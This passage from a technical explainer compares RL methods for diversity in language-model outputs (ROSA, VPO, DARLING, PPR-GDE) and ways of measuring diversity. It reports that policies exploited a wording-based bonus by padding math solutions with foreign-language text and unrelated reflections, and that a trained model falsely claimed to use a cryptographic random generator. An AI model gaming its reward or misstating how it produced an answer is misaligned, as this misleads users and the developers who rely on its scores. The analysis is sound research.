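Here $w^{\top} r(y)$ is the weighted total of the answer's rewards. Mathematically, this is ROSA's objective with a particular distribution over reward functions, as both papers note. Any answer that is the unique best for some range of weights is worth including in the set. In the story example, with heist fans' and ghost fans' scores as the two rewards, the haunted bank story has the highest total for a quarter of all weightings, so the ideal set of three contains all three stories. If the haunted bank story scored 0.49 with both groups, and each group's favourite scored 1 with that group and 0 with the other, the haunted bank story would never have the highest total and including it would not improve VPO's objective.

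ROSA samples responses independently, in parallel and without a special prompt, and assigns credit to each one separately. A VPO policy writes its answers one after another in a single output, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones. This requires the model to follow a list format, and the whole list receives one score, which doesn't indicate which answer deserved the credit.

ROSA and VPO also differ in whether the variety appears across separate responses or within a single list. ROSA's policy has to vary from one request to the next, because each sample is drawn without reference to the others. A policy can satisfy VPO's objective by writing the same varied list every time. That may suit someone who wants ten story ideas at once, but thousands of people who send the same prompt would get the same ideas.

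Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained small Qwen models on mazes, multi-step questions (MuSiQue and EUREQA) and software tool calls (ToolRL), with three answers per list. The table shows the average score of the best of 30 answers under the fixed reward weighting used to train ordinary GRPO. The fourth column shows a method that trains for the best of several samples under the same weighting.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Best-of-several, one weighting | VPO |
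|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on every task, but its lead over the best-of-several method is smaller, and it has no lead on ToolRL. In the mazes, 30 attempts by the untrained model beat every trained model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so small differences could be due to chance.

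Their controls support the claim that random weights and a set-level maximum work together. On MuSiQue, random weights with one answer per output scored 0.728, the same as GRPO, and lists scored under a fixed weighting reached only 0.633. They also tried putting the desired weights in the prompt, much as a personalised policy is given a description of its user. In the maze task, the policy prompted this way gave the same result for all the weights.

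The extra variety lowers the quality of a single answer. In separate MuSiQue runs, single answers scored an average of 0.663 with VPO and 0.735 with GRPO. GRPO's pools of 30 answers contained an average of 1.33 distinct reward patterns, compared with 3.33 for VPO and 4.04 for the untrained model. Raising GRPO's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 improved its best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, still below VPO's 0.847 at the lower temperature. On EUREQA, using a temperature of 1.5 instead of 0.7 for both methods narrowed VPO's lead from 0.034 to 0.014.

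### Where the reward functions come from

VPO showed no such gain in its one open-ended test. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback prompts, using five of ArmoRM's attribute scores as the rewards. A single VPO answer scored 0.700, the same as the untrained model and below GRPO's 0.741. For the best of about 50 answers, VPO scored 0.776 and GRPO 0.779. The attributes included helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which don't distinguish a heist story from a ghost story. The five scores had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's answers, so nearly every weighting preferred the same response.

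ROSA includes no open-ended language test, and it would face the same problem there, because someone has to supply reward functions that differ on which answers are good. The group-specific reward models in MaxMin-RLHF or the user latents in VPL are possible sources, but neither paper tests this use. Reward ensembles would be easier to obtain, but some of the differences between their models' scores are plain mistakes. If one of five reward models badly overrates a poor story, the other four models' low scores bring down the average. Under ROSA, the story is rewarded for scoring highest under that one model, and the low scores from the other four do not reduce that reward.

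## How does a bonus for differing from other samples work?

ROSA and VPO need several reward functions that favour different answers, and such functions are hard to find for open-ended prompts. A diversity bonus works with a single reward model and a way to tell whether two responses differ. It gives a response a higher reward when it differs from the rest of its group. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such a bonus on general chat and creative writing, using a method they call DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning).

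### How DARLING scores a group

For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and a reward model scores the quality of each. A small classifier, trained on human judgements, then decides which responses say the same thing, which sorts the group into semantic classes. The diversity of a response is the share of the other seven that belong to different classes. If a response's class has $s$ members in a group of $n$, its reward in training is

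$$R_{\text{DARLING}}(y) = R(y) \times \frac{n - s}{n - 1}$$

The paper illustrates the diversity calculation with four answers to a request for a joke about programming. Two of the jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its share is 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others, so each has a share of 1.

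If the reward model gives all four jokes 0.8, the bug jokes get 0.53 each and the others keep 0.8. Subtracting the group's average of 0.67 leaves an advantage of −0.13 for each bug joke and +0.13 for each of the others. Ordinary GRPO would give all four an advantage of zero.

The formula printed in the paper contains an error. It defines diversity as an average distance between responses, but sets that distance to a classifier output that equals 1 when two responses are equivalent. Implemented as printed, it would give the bug jokes a diversity of 1/3 and the original jokes 0, so training would reward repetition. The example makes sense only if the distance is 1 when two responses differ.

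### What the bonus does for rare answers

This kind of bonus can correct an imbalance that the model inherits from the reference model and that an ordinary reward leaves in place. In the earlier example of nine lighthouse-keeper stories for every bus-driver story, a typical group of eight might have seven lighthouse stories and one bus story. If all eight score 0.8, each lighthouse story earns 0.11 and the bus story earns 0.8.

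This advantage shrinks as bus stories become more common and disappears when the two kinds are equally frequent. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the original nine-to-one ratio. In idealised training with groups of eight and β = 0.05, the two effects balance when about 58% of stories are about the lighthouse keeper. At β = 0.001, the value Li and colleagues used for open-ended tasks, the split is almost exactly even.

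However, the bonus can only help a mode that appears in the group. If the policy writes a certain kind of story once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight samples won't contain one.

### Results on open-ended prompts

Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the models' scores before and after training. The first two score columns are percentage win rates, judged by GPT-4o. AlpacaEval compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length, and the Arena-Hard column covers that benchmark's creative-writing prompts. The EQ-Bench column is a rating based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's comparisons of creative writing. The last column counts distinct semantic classes on NoveltyBench.

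| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | EQ-Bench | Distinct classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1346 | 3.15 |
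| 70B, DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 | 4.26 |

GRPO raised the 8B model's quality but removed about 60% of the distinct classes. With DARLING, the count ended slightly above its starting level. The 70B model started with much less variety, and DARLING raised its count by 44%, so the bonus can add variety as well as preserve it. DARLING also beat GRPO on every quality measure in the table. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a policy that tries more kinds of response has more chances to find good ones.

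The sample outputs show some drawbacks. One prompt asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet and says a single suggestion is enough, with no need for the thought process behind it. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" in all four samples. After DARLING training, the model suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with several lines of reasons. Asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model always chose 53. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three responses it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator.

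These explanations could inflate the count of distinct answers. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, but a shopper would get the same suggestion twice. The classifier that counts classes on NoveltyBench learned from the same human annotations as the one used in training, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to exploit errors that both classifiers make.

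### How much of the gain comes from the bonus?

Besides adding the bonus, DARLING drops a step from the GRPO baseline. It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the 8B model.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | Distinct classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, with division (GRPO) | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
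| No bonus, without division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Bonus, with division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Bonus, without division (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Without the division, ordinary GRPO scores 68.1% on creative prompts, compared with 68.8% for DARLING. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the bonus itself made no detectable difference to quality there. On AlpacaEval, dropping the division accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points that separate DARLING from GRPO. The claim that diversity improves quality is therefore weaker than the main results suggest, though the bonus doesn't appear to reduce quality on these two tests.

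The two changes increase variety much more together than separately. The bonus alone adds 1.27 distinct classes and dropping the division alone adds 0.20, but the combination adds 3.41.

Li and colleagues argue that the division amplifies noise in a learned reward when scores are close together. The earlier example of four near-tied stories suggests why this would weaken the bonus in particular. After division, the stories have advantages of up to 1.3 and the four jokes have advantages of −1 and +1, so the push towards whichever story scored slightly higher is stronger than the push against repetition. Without division, the stories' advantages are at most 0.03 and the jokes' are ±0.13, so the correction for repetition is larger.

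In mathematics, where a program gives each answer exactly 0 or 1, dropping the division from GRPO had almost no effect.

Li and colleagues got similar results when they put quality and diversity on the same scale and added them instead of multiplying them. The sum gave 5.23 distinct classes, and the product gave 5.49. With the sum, the win rate was slightly higher on Arena-Hard's creative prompts (69.2% against 68.8%) and lower on AlpacaEval (53.2% against 55.2%). They chose multiplication mainly because it is simpler and doesn't require a weight for each reward.

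The same comparison includes Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding and don't appear in the main results. The win rate on these was 33.9% with GRPO, 32.7% with the sum and 31.1% with DARLING. The margins of error overlap, so the decline could be chance. If it is real, DARLING lowered quality on tasks that have fewer good answers. It is unclear whether the bonus caused the decline, because the test without division didn't cover hard prompts.

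### When variety outranks quality

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ROSA, objects that a multiplicative bonus can rank a worse policy above a better one. If all eight responses in a group give the same perfect answer, every share is zero and so is every reward. More generally, if $k$ of the eight give the one correct answer and the rest are wrong, the group's total reward is

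$$\frac{k\,(8 - k)}{7}$$

Four correct answers earn a total of 2.3, while seven earn only 1. Similarly, in a simulation from the paper with three possible answers, a policy split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one ranks above a policy that is right almost every time. A varied set of mediocre answers can also score higher than a uniform set of excellent ones. Ten equally likely answers with a quality of 0.3 have an expected reward of 0.27, whereas a single excellent answer given every time has a reward of zero.

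This ranking matters less in training than it appears, because DARLING's update compares responses within a group, not the totals of different groups. With four right answers and four wrong ones, each right answer gets a reward of 0.57 and each wrong one gets zero, so right answers become more likely. They also become more likely with seven right answers and one wrong one, where the rewards are 0.14 and zero. When all eight are right, the prompt gives no learning signal, as in ordinary GRPO.

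The ROSA paper also criticises the update for ignoring how each response changes the diversity shares of the others, so training doesn't follow the true gradient of the total reward. This helps in the example with one right answer, because the true gradient would lead to a policy that is right half the time.

A problem remains when the alternatives are mediocre rather than worthless. Suppose seven stories in a group share an excellent idea and score 1, and the eighth has a different, mediocre idea and scores 0.3. The excellent stories earn 0.14 each and the mediocre one earns 0.3, so training makes the mediocre story more likely.

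The size of this effect depends on what else the policy could write. If there is one excellent idea that scores 1 and an unlimited supply of different mediocre ones that score 0.3, a policy that maximised the expected product would use the excellent idea only 35% of the time. Under DARLING's actual update, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, the policy ends up using it about 82% of the time, which gives an average quality of 0.87 instead of 1. If there are two equally excellent ideas, the policy stops using the mediocre ones and uses each excellent idea half the time.

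These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment, but they suggest that the bonus would lower quality most on prompts with a single outstanding answer. Most requests for stories or advice don't have one. Variety is of little use when a question has only one good answer, so a developer could leave the bonus off for those prompts.

In the mathematics tests, DARLING's semantic classes were methods of solution. Each problem has one correct final answer, but several methods may reach it. Wrong solutions always earned zero, however different they were. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on one attempt from 23.4% to 26.9%, and its pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.9 and 10.2 points.

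### The zero point of the reward model

Multiplication also works only if quality scores are positive. If the reward model gives all four programming jokes −2, the bug jokes end up with −1.33 and the original ones with −2, so repetition earns the higher reward.

Even positive scores can cause trouble, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix their zero point. Adding a constant $c$ to every score is harmless in ordinary training, but it changes DARLING's reward:

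$$(R + c) \times \text{share} = R \times \text{share} + c \times \text{share}$$

DARLING multiplies each output's quality score by its diversity score, so adding a constant $c$ to every quality score adds a diversity bonus with weight $c$. If the jokes score 5.8 each for quality instead of 0.8, the gap in reward between an original joke and a bug joke rises from 0.27 to 1.93. The reward model's zero point therefore controls the strength of the bonus, although DARLING has no explicit setting for it.

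Li and colleagues don't explain how they handle negative scores. The rise in variety suggests that the bonus usually worked in the intended direction, either because most scores were positive or because the software shifted them. A developer who applies the formula with another reward model first needs to check the range of that model's scores.

Adding the bonus avoids the reversal because a different response gains the same amount whatever its quality, but someone then has to choose the bonus's weight. In the ROSA paper's simulations, a small weight may not increase variety, and a large one produces optimal policies with low reward. Li and colleagues found that a sum worked well after they standardised both rewards. That is a sensible starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to work on other data.

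### Rewarding improbable responses

GRPO-Unlikeliness, which He, Fried and Welleck proposed in 2025 to encourage varied proofs, gives more credit to responses that the policy was unlikely to produce. It doesn't compare responses, and it needs no classifier because the policy already computes these probabilities.

Probability is a rough guide to whether an idea is new. A heist story in eccentric prose can be very improbable even if every other story in the group is about a heist. Longer responses also tend to be less probable, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. A method based on raw probability would therefore favour length as well as originality.

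In tests by Li and colleagues, GRPO-Unlikeliness recovered 45% of the distinct classes that GRPO had removed from the 8B model, and raised the 70B model's count slightly above its starting level. It improved creative-writing ratings on EQ-Bench but lowered win rates compared with GRPO, by 3.1 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard for the 8B model, and by 3.8 and 5.5 for the 70B model. DivPO, which trains on pairs chosen for both quality and diversity, kept more variety than GRPO-Unlikeliness in the 8B model but had lower win rates.

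DARLING may produce more variety than GRPO-Unlikeliness in large part because it leaves out the division. If the GRPO-Unlikeliness run kept the division, as the GRPO baseline did, the fair comparison is with the version of DARLING that also kept it. That version produced 3.35 distinct classes, slightly fewer than the 3.53 from GRPO-Unlikeliness, but its win rates were 6 to 10 points higher. Judging meaning instead of probability therefore seems to have helped quality more than variety.

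### Combining the bonus with comparisons in role-play

Some developers prefer comparing responses to scoring each one, since judges often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines such comparisons with a diversity bonus. Its method, PPR-GDE, trains models to answer in the voice of a given character.

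The method splits the group into random pairs, and a language model judges each pair twice, once in each order. A response wins only if the judge prefers it both times. The loser receives $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. The winner receives $\gamma$ times the length of the shortest winning response, divided by the winner's own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest one receives $\gamma/2$. If the two verdicts conflict, the method leaves both responses out of the update.

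For diversity, another model turns each response into a vector. PPR-GDE divides the group into subgroups and measures how far each vector lies from its subgroup's average. The nearest response gets a bonus of 0, the farthest gets 1 and the others fall in between. If the distances are nearly equal, nobody gets a bonus. The final reward is

$$R_{\text{pair}} + \lambda R_{\text{div}}$$

When λ is smaller than $\gamma$, a winner always gets a higher reward than a loser, however unusual the losing response is. DARLING's product does not guarantee this. But excluding ties weakens the bonus where it would be most useful. If two different stories are so close in quality that the judge's verdicts conflict, neither story gets the bonus.

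Cao and colleagues tested PPR-GDE on three small Qwen models. They measured variety by grouping the response vectors into clusters. The ability score in the table measures general response quality while the model stays in character, and higher is better.

| Model | Clusters, untrained | Clusters, GRPO | Clusters, PPR-GDE | Ability, GRPO | Ability, PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
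| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 | 2.44 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 | 2.99 | 2.25 |

PPR-GDE recovered between 22% and 37% of the clusters that GRPO had removed. It also kept the character's style better on all three models. Its effect on variety in wording was less consistent. The share of distinct two-word sequences was lower than with GRPO on the two larger models and much higher on the smallest, where GRPO had reduced it to 0.20.

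PPR-GDE changes the quality reward as well as adding a bonus, so the effect of the bonus is clearer from a test that removes it. On the 3B model, the version without the bonus produced 1.84 clusters and scored 2.81 for general ability. With the bonus, it produced 2.27 clusters and scored 2.60. Scores for style and knowledge of the character barely changed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging variety reduced general ability. They also report that the number of clusters rose steadily as λ increased, while the style score stayed about the same.

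Replacing the comparisons with ordinary scores, but keeping the diversity bonus, had a much larger effect. The number of clusters rose to 7.67, more than twice that of the untrained model, while the style score fell from 4.99 to 4.22. Cao and colleagues conclude that the bonus dominated training. The style score was still above the untrained model's 4.04, and general ability was 2.72, higher than with the full method. A smaller λ might have kept much of that variety with better role-play, but they tested different values of λ only in the version with comparisons.

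## When do two responses count as the same?

A diversity bonus rewards any difference between responses that its test can detect. If the test compares wording, a policy can earn the bonus by telling the same joke in new words, while a test that compares meaning may also accept a new reason for the same recommendation. Benchmarks need such a test too, so the choice affects both how much variety training produces and how much researchers report.

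### Wording, distance and entailment

The test that needs the least computation counts two responses as different if they share few n-grams, or short word sequences. This test fails on paraphrases. In one dataset, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one of them and paraphrased it five times. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports that the share of distinct n-grams correctly separated the varied sets from the paraphrased ones 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, while sentence embeddings did so 76% to 85% of the time. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) notes that n-gram overlap also drops to zero as texts get longer, which makes paraphrased material look new.

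Embedding tests count two responses as the same if their vectors are closer than a cut-off. These tests handle paraphrases better, but one cut-off has to work for every prompt. "You rolled a 14" and "You rolled a 17" are nearly identical sentences with different answers. Two versions of one plot, on the other hand, may be far apart if the setting changes. PPR-GDE, the role-play method, avoids a cut-off by ranking distances within each subgroup.

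Under mutual entailment, two responses are the same if each implies the other. This suits short factual answers but is too strict for stories, because changing the heroine's name means neither version implies the other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses a related score based on entailment models. On story prompts, three post-trained models scored between 1.02 and 1.15. The paper interprets these scores as a sign of logically distinct narratives, though it also finds that the stories converge in meaning.

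The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about training. That paper finds that post-training reduces variety in meaning but not in wording. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* finds that preference tuning reduces variety in form and preserves variety in content. The second paper counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold, so a model can score as more varied just by writing fewer bad answers.

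### The NoveltyBench classifier

DARLING's classifier is modelled on one that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues built for *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that have many acceptable answers. They count two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same.

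Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The paper's main text gives an accuracy of 79%, but an appendix gives 71%. Li and colleagues also give 79% for this classifier, so the higher figure is probably correct. With only 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have used the same 100 pairs to choose the classifier and set its cut-off, which would somewhat inflate the measured accuracy.

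The paper doesn't report how often two people agreed on the labels, so it is hard to know whether 79% is poor or close to the best any test could achieve. The 85% agreement rate it does report is for decisions about which prompts to include.

To count distinct answers, the benchmark samples ten responses to a prompt and sorts them into classes one at a time. It compares each response with a randomly chosen member of each existing class and adds it to the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes, while Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, averaged 6.74.

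Errors on pairs can distort these counts considerably. If the classifier were wrong on one pair in five, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would produce about 2 classes on average, and ten different answers only about 5.5. Real errors aren't independent, and counts can exceed 5.5, as Llama-3.2-1B's 6.74 does. Still, a model with a count of 2 may have given ten equivalent answers.

Since a model can also be varied by being bad, Zhang and colleagues combine variety with quality in a second measure:

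$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $d_i$ is 1 if the response starts a new class and 0 otherwise. The chance that a user asks for another response after each one is $p$, set to 0.8, so the weight $w_i$ is the chance that the user reaches response $i$. If a model gives the same answer ten times and its quality is 8, the utility is 1.8. If the second response is instead a new idea of equal quality, the utility rises to 3.2. Llama-3.2-1B had the most classes of the 20 models tested but a utility of only 2.81, while Gemma 2 2B had 5.66 classes and the highest utility, 4.63.

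### Longer texts and mathematics

The original classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, too few for most pairs of stories. For DARLING, Li and colleagues trained another small model, ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens. They used the same 1,000 labelled pairs and got 78% accuracy on the 100 test pairs. The new classifier can process whole stories, but its standard for when two stories differ still comes from the original labels. Its input also leaves out the prompt, so its output can't depend on whether the user asked for one shop or for a comparison of shops.

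Zhang and colleagues' labels don't cover mathematics, so Li and colleagues made new ones. They collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judge whether pairs used different strategies. A classifier trained on these judgments agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but this doesn't show how often it would agree with mathematicians. Llama's instructions also defined "different" broadly, since two solutions with the same general approach could count as different if they diverged in a crucial intermediate step.

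### From pairs to classes

A classifier that compares responses two at a time may not sort them into consistent groups. In story A, a lighthouse keeper refuses to leave when her light is automated. In story B, a lighthouse keeper rescues a stranger from a storm. In story C, a bus driver rescues a stranger from a storm. A classifier might match A with B because of the lighthouse and B with C because of the rescue, but not A with C, which share neither.

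The table shows each story's diversity share under four rules. A story's diversity share is the fraction of the other two stories that count as different from it.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the pairwise verdicts directly | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Join a class if any member matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join a class only if every member matches, in the order A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Compare with one random member, averaged over all orders (NoveltyBench) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

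If all three stories have a quality of 0.8, DARLING's product gives story C a reward of 0.4 under the first rule, zero under the second and 0.8 under the third. Under the third rule, C earns twice as much as A only because B was sorted when A was the only story with a class. Sorting the stories in the order C, B, A would give A the higher reward instead. If the order is random, this adds noise to training but no consistent bias.

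The first rule seems the most sensible here, because B adds least for a reader who already has A and C. Li and colleagues' formula averages over pairs, while their example with programming jokes first sorts the responses into classes. The two approaches give the same result when the verdicts are consistent, but Li and colleagues don't say what happens otherwise.

Adding a response to a class when it matches any member is the riskiest rule if the classifier makes mistakes. If eight responses are all different and the classifier wrongly matches a fifth of the 28 pairs, the five or six false matches can link much of the group into one class and remove most of the diversity bonus. Determinant-based scores for whole sets don't require sorting responses into classes because they use the degrees of similarity directly.

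### What a bonus for wording produced

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trained classifier is necessary. They replaced its output with the share of a response's four-token sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The table compares versions of the 8B Llama model trained without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Bonus | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | Distinct classes | Distinct 4-grams |
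|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Four-token sequences | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Classifier (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Judged quality was similar with either bonus, since the differences on creative prompts are within the margin of error. The wording bonus added 1.31 distinct classes and the classifier added 3.21. The classifier even produced slightly more varied wording than the wording bonus, perhaps because new ideas need new words. When training kept the division, the gap was much smaller, with 2.79 classes for the wording bonus and 3.35 for the classifier.

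In mathematics, the policy exploited the wording bonus, often by writing text in another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. In one example, it solved a geometry problem, then added a list of the hard parts, the lessons learned, similar problems in four dimensions and a difficulty rating.

This worked because adding unrelated text raises the share of unique sequences. Suppose a correct solution has 200 four-token sequences, 30% of which appear nowhere else in the group. Adding 200 unique sequences of chatter raises the share to 65%, so the reward more than doubles. The chatter doesn't affect the correctness score because the checker looks only at the final answer. Average accuracy on one attempt was 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's 23.4%. A learned reward for stories would probably penalise such obvious padding, but it might not penalise milder forms.

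### Asking a language model to judge

A judge model can follow written instructions about what matters, which a small classifier can't. But when Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to compare the 100 test pairs, both agreed with the human labels less often than the trained classifiers did. Li and colleagues also considered judge models too slow to use during training.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, got the opposite result by telling the judge the type of task. For creative writing, for example, the instructions define a difference as a change in elements such as plot, genre or setting. Eleven people who didn't see these definitions labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. The table shows each test's rank correlation with their majority vote, where 1 is perfect agreement.

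| Test | All pairs | Facts with several right answers | Advice | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Judges told the task type (three models) | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

The classifier did worse overall than a simple comparison of vocabulary. Each category contains only 15 pairs, so the per-category figures are rough, but the 0.13 for questions such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country" is a reason not to use the classifier on factual questions.

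The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement about judges. Li and colleagues asked judges whether the second response would give the reader substantially new information. An extra fact about the same wallet shop is new information, but it may not help someone who wanted the name of a shop. The judges in the other study had different instructions for each kind of task.

The case for using judges is weakest in creative writing, where embedding distance matched people's labels better than two of the three judges did. People also agreed with each other less often there, on 74% of labels compared with 92% for advice.

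### Sameness below the plot

A set of stories can have different plots and still feel alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines the type of opening and the emotional arc (how feeling rises and falls over a story), which the usual measures miss. Both became more uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal.

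If raters slightly favour stories that move from grief to acceptance, the policy can write about a lighthouse keeper, a bus driver and a getaway driver and give all three stories that arc. A classifier that distinguishes stories by plot would give each one the full diversity bonus, so nothing would offset the higher quality reward for the shared arc.

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require anyone to list such features in advance. A pretrained language model reads all the responses to a prompt in sequence. If they share a pattern, the later ones become easier to predict. The measure, which they call progressive conditional surprise, tracks how many bits per byte the model needs to encode each response after reading the earlier ones, averaged over random orders. The final score is

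$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h}$$

where $a_n$ is the figure for the last response and $\bar h$ is the average when the model reads each response on its own. The factor $C$ is there to stop random text from scoring highly. If responses take 1 bit per byte individually, $C$ is 0.5. A last response that still takes 0.9 bits gives a score of 0.45, and one that takes only 0.3 gives 0.15.

On general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the pretrained OLMo-2-7B to 0.329 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the fall came before any preference training, though some of that may be due to the chat format, which wasn't used with the pretrained model.

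The measure can respond to any pattern the reading model detects, which could include a shared arc, but Khoriaty and colleagues didn't test that. On human-written sets, its best accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings. It would also need changes before it could serve as a training reward, since in a test with artificial examples, a stronger reading model scored a set of scrambled responses higher (0.29) than a coherent set (0.19).

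### Facts, recommendations and stories

No single test suits all of these tasks. If a factual question has one right answer, developers should turn off the diversity bonus, because no difference between answers is worth rewarding. If the question has several right answers, the test should compare only the answers. "Mexico" and "Peru" count as different, but two replies that both say "Mexico" count as the same, even if one adds the population.

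For recommendations, the test should compare what each response recommends. Reasons should count only if the user asked for them or if they could change the user's choice. By that standard, DARLING's two Bellroy answers count as the same. Two of its four replies to a request for a random animal also count as the same, because both name the quokka, though they give different facts about it.

Whether variety is desirable is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues asked eight people for the best car to get in 2023 and got eight different answers, while five sampled replies from GPT-4o all named the same Toyota hybrid. They point out that each of those people would probably give the same answer if asked again. Someone asking for advice may want that consistency, even if several suggestions would serve a whole population better.

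A yes-or-no judgment is too coarse for stories, because two stories may match in some features and differ in others. Changing only the names shouldn't count as a difference, but changing the plot, point of view, setting, opening or emotional arc could. A judge could score these features separately, which would let the bonus fall when every plot is new but every ending is the same. This would be slower than using a classifier, and someone would still have to decide how much each feature matters.

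### Training and testing on the same labels

DARLING's training and NoveltyBench's count of distinct classes use different networks, so a quirk in one may not appear in the other. But a mistake in the labels they share could affect both. The problem could also spread because other evaluators reuse the benchmark's classifier. For example, UK Government BEIS's *NoveltyBench*, a ready-made version of the test, includes that classifier.

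Shared errors are unlikely to explain all of DARLING's gain. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, ten equivalent answers would produce 5.5 classes only if the classifier wrongly separated 80% of equivalent pairs. If it wrongly separated 40%, they would produce about 2.8 classes. The wording bonus is another check because it raised the number of classes without using the classifier's labels.

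The classifier's 79% accuracy doesn't show how well it works on responses from DARLING-trained models, because Zhang and colleagues measured it on responses from models that hadn't trained against such a classifier. A better test would have people label pairs of responses sampled after DARLING training as the same or different, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare their counts with the classifier's.

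## Does scoring a whole set of responses avoid the faults of pairwise bonuses?

A bonus for the average distance between pairs can favour a set of responses with only two ideas over a set with four. Suppose a policy writes four stories, two with the same heist plot and two with the same ghost plot, and the embedding model gives the two plots orthogonal vectors. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, stories that share a plot are 0 apart and stories that don't are 1 apart. Four of the six pairs have different plots, so the average distance is 0.67. Four stories with different plots, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the others, have an average distance of only 0.60.

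The fault appears only when the alternatives are fairly alike. If the four different stories had similarities below one third, average distance would favour them too. But stories written for the same prompt often share a subject and style, so higher similarities are plausible.

### Measuring variety as volume

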